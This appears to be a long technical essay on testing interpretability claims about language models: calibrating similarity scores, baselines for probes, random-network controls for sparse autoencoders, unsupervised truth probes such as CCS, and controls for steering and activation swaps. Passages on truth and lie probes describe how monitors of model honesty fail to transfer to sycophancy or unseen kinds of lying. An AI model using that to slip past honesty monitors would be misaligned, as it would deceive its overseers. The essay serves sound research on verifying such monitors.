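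The shuffling test assumes that any caption could equally well have gone with any image if the models were unrelated. Ten photographs of the same bird would violate this assumption, and a researcher would then have to shuffle within groups or move whole groups together. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA, so a reader with the activations can check a pair of models in seconds.

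### What vanished and what survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Platonic comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between its scores and the language model's capability across the pairings.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
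| CKA with a bias-corrected formula (global) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, the fit after rotating one set of vectors onto the other (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 (local) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 (local) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(They computed the Procrustes figures on a smaller set of models because that measure is slow.)

After calibration, the global trend largely disappeared, while the local one barely changed. All 204 pairings remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the vision and language models do share some global structure, but the calibrated global scores no longer clearly increased as the language models improved. The trend fell to −0.01 on one version of CKA but only to 0.45 on another, so the size of the remaining trend evidently depends on details of the method.

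From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They added that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence for this was that a version of CKA that counts only very near pairs gave raw scores close to 1, but about 0 after calibration. This clearly shows that a high raw score can be meaningless, but it's weaker evidence that models disagree about distances. If the measure is so narrow that each input counts as similar only to itself, it can't detect agreement on distances even when there is some.

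### Tests and replies from 2026

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues ran an independent test in astronomy. In *The Platonic Universe*, they compared eleven families of models on galaxy images and spectra, measuring how well each model's vectors predicted physical properties such as stellar mass. The better models predicted these properties, the more they agreed on neighbours, but they did not agree more on global structure as measured by CKA. The local pattern held even between spectra and images, which share almost no low-level features, so it isn't limited to captions and photographs.

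The global result is less secure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrated CKA still rises with language-model size if you fix the layer in advance, either in the middle of the model or at the end. The trend may therefore disappear partly because the calibration is applied to the maximum across layers. Layers can have different chance levels, and the highest sets the threshold for all of them, which could hide real agreement in a layer with a lower chance level. Fixing the layer avoids this problem because there is no search across layers to correct for.

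Another challenge came from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which found convergence in global as well as local structure, provided the measure ignores exact distances. Its global measure compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the points. But a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on nearest neighbours will share many links for that reason alone. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the overlap between trees mostly repeated the overlap between nearest neighbours. The number of other shared links was above chance but showed no established trend as models grew.

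Even the neighbour result depends on the size of the test. The ten nearest of 1,023 images are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap falls as the collection grows. On broad categories, vision and language models matched about as well as two models of the same kind could, but they matched less well on the order of items within a category. So a "local" match in a small test may mean that both models put birds near birds, even if they differ on which birds are most alike. The paper also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models.

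The wording of captions can also affect the score, because two accurate captions of the same photograph can mention different things. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a raw score mixes a model's agreement with the image and its sensitivity to the wording. Correcting for the wording changed the ranking of models in two datasets and the interpretation of trends with scale. Shuffling captions can't make this correction because it only shows what unrelated data would score.

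For triage, researchers can safely rely on the claim that vision and language models share neighbours well above chance, at least for broad categories. The claim of global convergence should get a "note" until researchers agree on how to handle the choice of layer. No similarity score could establish the claim about reality itself. As *Reality and Practice* argues, the mathematics compares relations among inputs, and the Platonic interpretation is added to it. Models might agree because they learned from the same human habits of describing and photographing things.

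### What to ask of any score

The first thing to look for is what the procedure excluded. Barring the input words as answers is one example, but limiting the vocabulary can matter just as much. If a result changes easily with the vocabulary cut-off, it mostly reflects the cut-off. Nissim and colleagues ran "man is to doctor as woman is to..." through a published method that considers only the 50,000 most frequent words, and the answer was "midwife". With 10,000 words it was "nurse", and with 100,000 it was "gynecologist", which had missed the original cut-off by fewer than 2,000 places.

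Researchers should then check what the authors searched over. A preprint that reports a striking pattern "at layer 17" should explain why it chose layer 17. If the authors ran independent tests on 32 layers at the 5% level, they had about an 81% chance of at least one false positive even if no layer had a real effect. Trying several prompts, token positions or ways of preparing the vectors makes the search larger still. To account for this, the authors can run the same search on shuffled data, or choose the layer on half of the data and report its score on the other half. If they did neither, researchers should treat the headline number as an upper estimate.

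Selective reporting is harder to detect. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a study of racial and religious bias that had gone through three versions. In the first, the authors had accidentally run their queries backwards, yet still found examples that appeared to confirm the bias. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the results in the last version, one of the reported words ranked about 7,000th on average in the list of answers. A reader can ask for the top ten answers to every query, including the uninteresting ones. For a claim about convergence, a reader can ask for the full list of models and datasets the authors tried, because a shuffle can't correct for comparisons they left out.

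## What must a probe beat before its accuracy counts?

Suppose a preprint reports that a probe predicts sentiment from a language model's activations with 80% accuracy on new film reviews. That beats the 50% a coin toss would score, but the probe might do just as well if the model had learned nothing, because reviews containing "awful" are mostly negative and the activations reveal which words a review contains.

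To see why, suppose the representation of a review is the average of its words' embeddings, and the embeddings are random numbers. A linear probe with weights w gives the review this score:

w · (1/T) Σ nᵥeᵥ = (1/T) Σ nᵥ(w · eᵥ)

where T is the number of words in the review, nᵥ is how often word v occurs and eᵥ is its embedding. The right-hand side is a weighted word count, in which each word's weight is w · eᵥ. Training the probe adjusts these weights, so it can learn to count "awful" against a review and "superb" in its favour. Everything it knows about sentiment comes from the labels on its training examples.

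Four baselines help to exclude explanations of this kind:

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | Trains the same probe on meaningless labels | The probe is so flexible that it could have learned almost anything |
| Untrained network | Repeats the analysis on a copy with random weights | The input and the architecture are enough, without any training |
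| The words alone | Predicts the target from word counts, spelling or static embeddings | The text gives the answer away before the layers do any work |
| Rival property | Tests the probe where the target and the rival come apart | The probe reads something that usually accompanies the target |

### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. Since the tags follow no pattern, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

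selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have learned nearly any set of tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

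Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker test. If every test example is new, a probe trained on shuffled labels will score at about chance, however flexible it is, so beating that score shows only that the result wasn't luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), for instance, compared geography probes with the average of ten runs on shuffled targets. Shuffling breaks the link between a place and whatever the model encodes about its location, but also the link between "-ville" and France, so a probe that used only the spelling of names would still beat the shuffled runs.

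Control tasks are also limited because they assume that the probe does all the memorising, which is false if the model itself contributes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained model as part of its probe, which scored 74% on random tags. By selectivity, this probe looked like the worst of those compared, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite.

### An untrained network

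In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content. A scan measures thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

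*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they found the directions along which the averages varied most and tested whether position along each direction correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe scored above chance.

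A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. With 200 tests, about ten will pass the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.00025 here, and weak correlations like these are unlikely to meet it. But the correction can't remove an effect that is real and uninteresting. A random network's activations carry information about the words, so a probe with enough data will still beat chance significantly after any correction.

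The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. The researcher gives the network new random weights many times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and calculates the p-value as with shuffled captions. Twenty random networks are enough for a result at the 5% level, because p is 1/21 if the trained network beats them all.

The paper applied this test to the real BERT, using 100 random networks and 1,000 review sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers came closer. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers passed. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, but probe accuracy on this test is no evidence that training put it there.

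An untrained network can also be too severe a baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's own word vectors. These are the results for linear probes:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

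A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But individual words are harder to recognise from that layer's activations, so its probe is probably relying more on grammatical information that ELMo learned from context. If a preprint's model only ties with an untrained network, a control task can show whether the two scores have different causes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the field's errors into four failure modes. Estimation error covers noise, such as results that change with the random seed, and missing corrections for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a straight line is fitted to a ring. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so two probes can score the same on one dataset and disagree on the next. The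 introduction described the fourth, estimand/claim mismatch. The random BERT result combines estimation error with mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes much of the mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues also used random networks to test methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Some methods produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. The output of these methods also resembled that of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

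### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same check has caused trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers often score SAE features by automated interpretation. One language model reads the texts that most activate a feature and writes a description, then a model uses that description to predict where the feature will be active. A high score is supposed to mean that the feature represents something intelligible.

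In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. Automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. So a network can produce interpretable features without training, as long as each token always has the same input vector.

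Defenders of SAEs replied in a GreaterWrong forum thread. Several blamed the scoring method, because many features of a random network respond to a single token, and a description like "active on the word *file*" is easy to write and check. One researcher offered to bet that features from random networks were "qualitatively much worse". Others pointed out that Anthropic had made this comparison in 2023 on a one-layer model. Apart from the single-token features, Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the random model's features.

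Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread stayed low in the randomised models but grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. So training changes what SAEs find, but the usual score doesn't reflect the difference. When a feature labelled "deception" has a high interpretability score, readers should check whether it is active on many different wordings or mostly on the word "lie".

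In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether swapping features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

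These headline comparisons make the baselines sound more random than they were. The closest match came from SAEs whose feature directions started at random and could move as long as their cosine with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That left the features plenty of room to learn, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the study's main model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (its vectors have 2,304 numbers). SAEs with fixed random directions did worse, accounting for 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for trained SAEs of the same design, and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing.

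The sparse probing result is more damaging. This test picks the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so at least one was likely to fit any concept fairly well. A preprint that reports finding "the feature for" a concept by searching a large SAE should therefore also report the same search on a random one.

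Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of them active far more often than others. The four SAE designs they tried each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reached a similar view after auditing the standard test suite, and recommends dropping two of its measures because they failed badly. The most reliable measure was a form of sparse probing, but even that did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same design.

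### The words alone

Some of the best-known probe results are maps. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. When they plotted the predictions, a recognisable map of the world appeared. They also trained probes to predict dates.

Place names are full of clues, though. A system that had never read a word of geography could learn from the probe's training examples that names ending in "-ville" tend to be in France or America. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go by predicting the coordinates from short strings of letters in the names. This gives a floor, the score that a probe has to exceed before it is evidence about the model. Garg then reports how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

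share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores are R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for, and the ceiling here is 1.

Spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The Llama-2 probes closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score of 1. On the world map, closing 77% of the gap raises R² from 0.61 to about 0.91, which is a large gain. In New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37). The published scores there were 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest, so they are no evidence of a street-level map. Borough names and numbers in the text could account for them.

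Static embeddings are a stricter baseline than spelling because they already contain what the model learned about each token. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for the world map in Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. Averaging the embeddings of the tokens in each name gave an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer. Passing these embeddings through layers with random weights lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final score with trained layers was about 25 standard deviations above the scores with random ones, so the trained layers clearly add something, but most of the map was already in the embedding table.

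That table is a product of training, so finding a map there isn't trivial. But it does suggest that the map comes from simple word co-occurrence, since places near each other tend to appear in the same texts, and we have already seen co-occurrence produce parallelograms and hierarchies. The 0.45 is also lower than the 0.61 that Garg got from spelling. The two studies used different prediction methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a small model's "map" may contain little information beyond what is in the place names. A reader can set aside the New York map and rely on the narrower claim that Llama-2's activations carry more information about world geography than the names do.

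Garg ran the same test on other well-known probes. One set predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only short sequences of text from the conversation scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these traits, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model forms an internal representation of its user. This matters for alignment because a monitor that only detects what is written in the conversation is no more useful than reading it.

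The results were more favourable for Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves, then probed it for the state of the board. A baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores all flips gives the right state for 80% of squares. A linear probe for black, white or empty scored only 74%. But when Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, a linear probe scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The model's activations therefore do encode the flips, and the original linear probe did poorly because it labelled discs by colour instead of by whose turn it was.

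### A rival property

A probe can outperform a baseline that uses only the text and still track the wrong thing. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, researchers transplanted activations from a model writing out its reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. A probe could predict which transplants would produce the right answer, but activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so the probe might only have been detecting each activation's position in the reasoning.

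*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations from the same position to test whether its probes relied on position alone. This preserved any advantage that came from position and removed all others. All 50 of the main probes still beat the shuffled baseline, so their accuracy did not come from position alone. Researchers can use the same method to control for any other property they can measure, such as sentence length or topic.

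The difficult cases are those where nobody thought of the rival that the probe had to beat. The best example is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS looks for a direction that separates true answers from false ones without using labels. That would be valuable for alignment, because people may one day need to check a model's honesty on questions they can't answer themselves.

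CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No", so that the last word alone doesn't dominate. It then trains a probe that gives each version a probability p of being true, by minimising this quantity over all the questions:

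[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The researchers hoped that few properties other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. This probe has a perfect loss but has nothing to do with truth, so the loss alone can't identify which probe tracks truth, a problem called non-identifiability.

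CCS may still work despite the proof. The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. What CCS finds depends on which properties stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test it in practice.

Researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and asked whether each was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS predicted the sentiment well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. These probes can't simply detect "Banana", because a probe's output has to flip between the "positive" and "negative" versions of each prompt, and both versions contain the same added word. The probe needs a direction that groups "positive" with one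 word and "negative" with the other, and Chinchilla's activations evidently contained one.

Another prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and CCS predicted that opinion regardless of the review. The prompt called Alice an expert whom everyone copies, which a defender could argue invites the model to treat her opinion as the answer. People who want to use CCS worry about this situation because they need to know what the model itself represents as true, and the method can return the view of someone mentioned in the text. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude to companies without giving her opinion on each example. Almost half of the probes learned Alice's view, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

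The consistency formula also matters little. Taking the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most works about 97–98% as well as CCS on the original tests. Both methods seem to find whatever property is most prominent. Later work such as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distracting properties first, but this helps only if truth is the most prominent property left. A reader can set aside the claim that logical consistency picks out knowledge. A "truth direction" that a new preprint finds without labels needs a test with a planted distractor like Alice, which only requires changing the prompt.

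### Do truth probes work on new questions?

Most truth probes now learn from labelled statements, so the researcher at least chooses the target. Wording alone can't explain their best results. Garg trained a text classifier on true and false number comparisons, where the wording nearly gives away the answer, and tested it on statements about Spanish translations. It scored 49%, while the published probes, trained and tested in the same way, reached 97%.

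Depending on the layer, a probe trained to detect truth can still detect a correlated property instead. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. It used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on statements without "not", but on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. They were probably detecting whether two things go together, such as Paris and France, which would give "Paris is not in France" a high score even though it is false. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Testing only statements without "not" would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers to layer 4.

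A probe can score well on one kind of dishonesty and fail on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and each scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data. But probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on those five types. Probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28, well below chance.

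Training a probe on many datasets at once helps. In the same study, a probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. This result is limited because the probe had seen examples of each kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a harder test, training probes on three datasets and testing them on a fourth. For Mistral-7B, training on three datasets instead of one improved performance by 42 percentage points on one unseen dataset and 33 on another. The other four instruction-tuned models also improved, but GPT-2 base models gained at most 5 points.

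The literature review in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes still have trouble with transfer, citing recent studies in which truth probes did poorly on unfamiliar data or in which paraphrases and typos disrupted them. Researchers also disagree about whether truth lies along one direction or several.

Researchers can safely rely on the claim that language models' activations carry information about truth beyond what the wording reveals. A claim that a particular probe detects lies needs a test on a kind of lie absent from the probe's training data, because a score of 0.95 on new examples of the kinds it was trained on doesn't predict how it will do on others. Some researchers have also applied truth probes to models' statements about their own sentience, which are even further from the probes' training data.

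## Does the model use the structure?

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still read information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Before any intervention, researchers can get some evidence by comparing a probe's output with the model's answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) did this for yes-or-no questions about which of two events causes the other. It found that the activations could encode the correct causal direction even when the model's answer did not express it. If a probe is right where the model is wrong, the model is probably not using what the probe reads, at least for that answer.

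*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap more directly. It split a true-or-false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only on matching the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

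The gap between what probes can recover and what the model uses also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, probes could often recover a word's parent category from Qwen3 14B, but changing the directions they found had little effect on its predictions. In two Llama models, the probes recovered the category well, and changing the directions did affect predictions.

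### Removing, swapping and steering

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The dot product h · v is the activation's position along that direction. There are three common ways to change it:

removing: h − (h · v)v
swapping: h + (h′ · v − h · v)v
steering: h + αv

Here h′ is the activation from another input and α is a number the researcher chooses. In the toy model, the gender direction is (1, 2), which becomes (1, 2)/√5 when scaled to length 1. Removing it turns both king (5, 1) and queen (6, 3) into (3.6, −1.8), so the rest of the model would process them identically. Replacing king's position along the gender direction with queen's gives (6, 3), which is queen. Steering king by adding ten times (1, 2) gives (15, 21), which is unlike any word in the model.

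Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues found a property's directions with a probe, removed them and measured the change in performance. Performance may drop because the same directions also carry other information. If it doesn't drop, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using the information, because another part of the network may take over.

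Swapping allows a more precise prediction, that the output will change to suit the other input. The model does compute the new position for that other input, although the position may never occur together with the rest of the activation. Steering is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because a large α can produce activations that no text would produce.

### Controls for an intervention

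The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, which shows how much an arbitrary change of that size affects the output. This control is easy to beat if the model is insensitive to most random directions. A stricter control scales each random vector until it disturbs predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used both controls, and a third that kept the training examples but shuffled their labels. It built its steering vectors from contrasting examples. Across 109 settings, these vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the steering vector's direction matters, though other directions might work too.

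Shuffled controls can contain some of the real direction. If researchers randomly flip the sign of the difference within each of n contrasting pairs and average the results, about 1/√n of the true difference typically remains. With 25 pairs, about a fifth remains, and this matters more once they rescale the control to full length. *SteerCheck* (2026) argues for measuring this overlap before crediting an effect to a labelled direction.

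Researchers should also state the expected effect in advance, because people who read the outputs afterwards can usually find a theme in them. They should report on how many inputs the behaviour changed as predicted, since an average can hide failures. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Researchers should run this test even when a plot shows clean separation, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between how far apart the contrasting activations were and how well steering worked.

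Finally, the intervention should leave unrelated abilities intact. If removing a "geography" direction makes a model worse at naming capitals, the model should still be able to add numbers and write grammatical sentences. Otherwise, the intervention may have damaged the model in general.

### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a shape that passed a demanding causal test. They grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In some groups, the days of the week or the months lay in order around a circle.

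The test of whether models use these circles had 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give (7 and 12).

They then intervened on Mistral and Llama. They trained a probe to map the activation at the weekday's position in the prompt onto a circle, placing day number a at

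(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

They moved this point from one day to another, such as from Monday to Friday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, which removed other traces of Monday. If later layers use the circle to determine the day, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Sunday.

In the early layers, moving the point shifted the models' preferences almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. Moving the point usually worked better than swapping the five dimensions along which the activations varied most. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, when the models had already copied the day to the end of the prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle from the SAE worked nearly as well, even though it hadn't been fitted to this task.

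This is strong evidence that later layers can read the day from the circle. It doesn't show how they add two days, because changing the day should change the answer whatever method the model uses.

### Why GPT-2 has a circle it can't use

The circle also appears in word2vec embeddings, which come from word co-occurrence alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) attributes the circle to a symmetry in text, in that how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year.

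Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C(d) be the strength of association between months d steps apart. Embedding methods of this kind keep the strongest patterns in the table of associations, meaning patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. A wave that goes round once a year is such a pattern:

Σ C(d) cos(2π(i + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πd/12)] × cos(2πi/12)

where both sums run over all twelve values of d. The equation holds because d steps forward and d steps back have the same association, so the sine terms cancel. The matching sine wave is rescaled by the same factor, and plotting one wave against the other puts the months on a circle. Because association weakens with distance, the once-a-year waves are stronger than faster ones and dominate the plot.

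Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. Like the word analogies, the circle of months remained when they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because words like "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for embeddings of musical chords.

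Training on text can therefore produce a neat circle whether or not the model ever calculates with it.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to calculate months, rather than turning round the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. A probe couldn't reliably find the answer's circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. More tellingly, when the researchers copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

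Swapping activations in the other direction distinguished between the two explanations. Activations from a month question, inserted into an addition prompt, made the model output the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both correspond to March. If the model had computed the month by rotating around a circle of twelve positions, its activations would not have preserved that difference.

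The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part left it at 86%.

A reader can rely on the claim that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can read days and months from the circle. The claim that language models do calendar arithmetic by rotating the circle deserves no more than a "note". Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, so other models may work differently.

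### An effect through a dormant pathway

A swap can change the output as predicted and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output through h₃. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

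Now we give the network x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. The positions along this direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), making (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the signal itself, but it changed only because the variation in h₁ switched on h₂.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. To avoid repeating John, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction inside that MLP that had the desired effect when swapped. They used distributed alignment search,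 which trains a direction to have that effect.

They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Above 100%, the preference reverses on average.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Main activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

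In the MLP, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the main activation, the effect survived both checks. The researchers could also find a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights. The method can therefore succeed where the model has learned nothing, as probes can on untrained networks.

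### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. Real activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that is partly disconnected isn't necessarily false.

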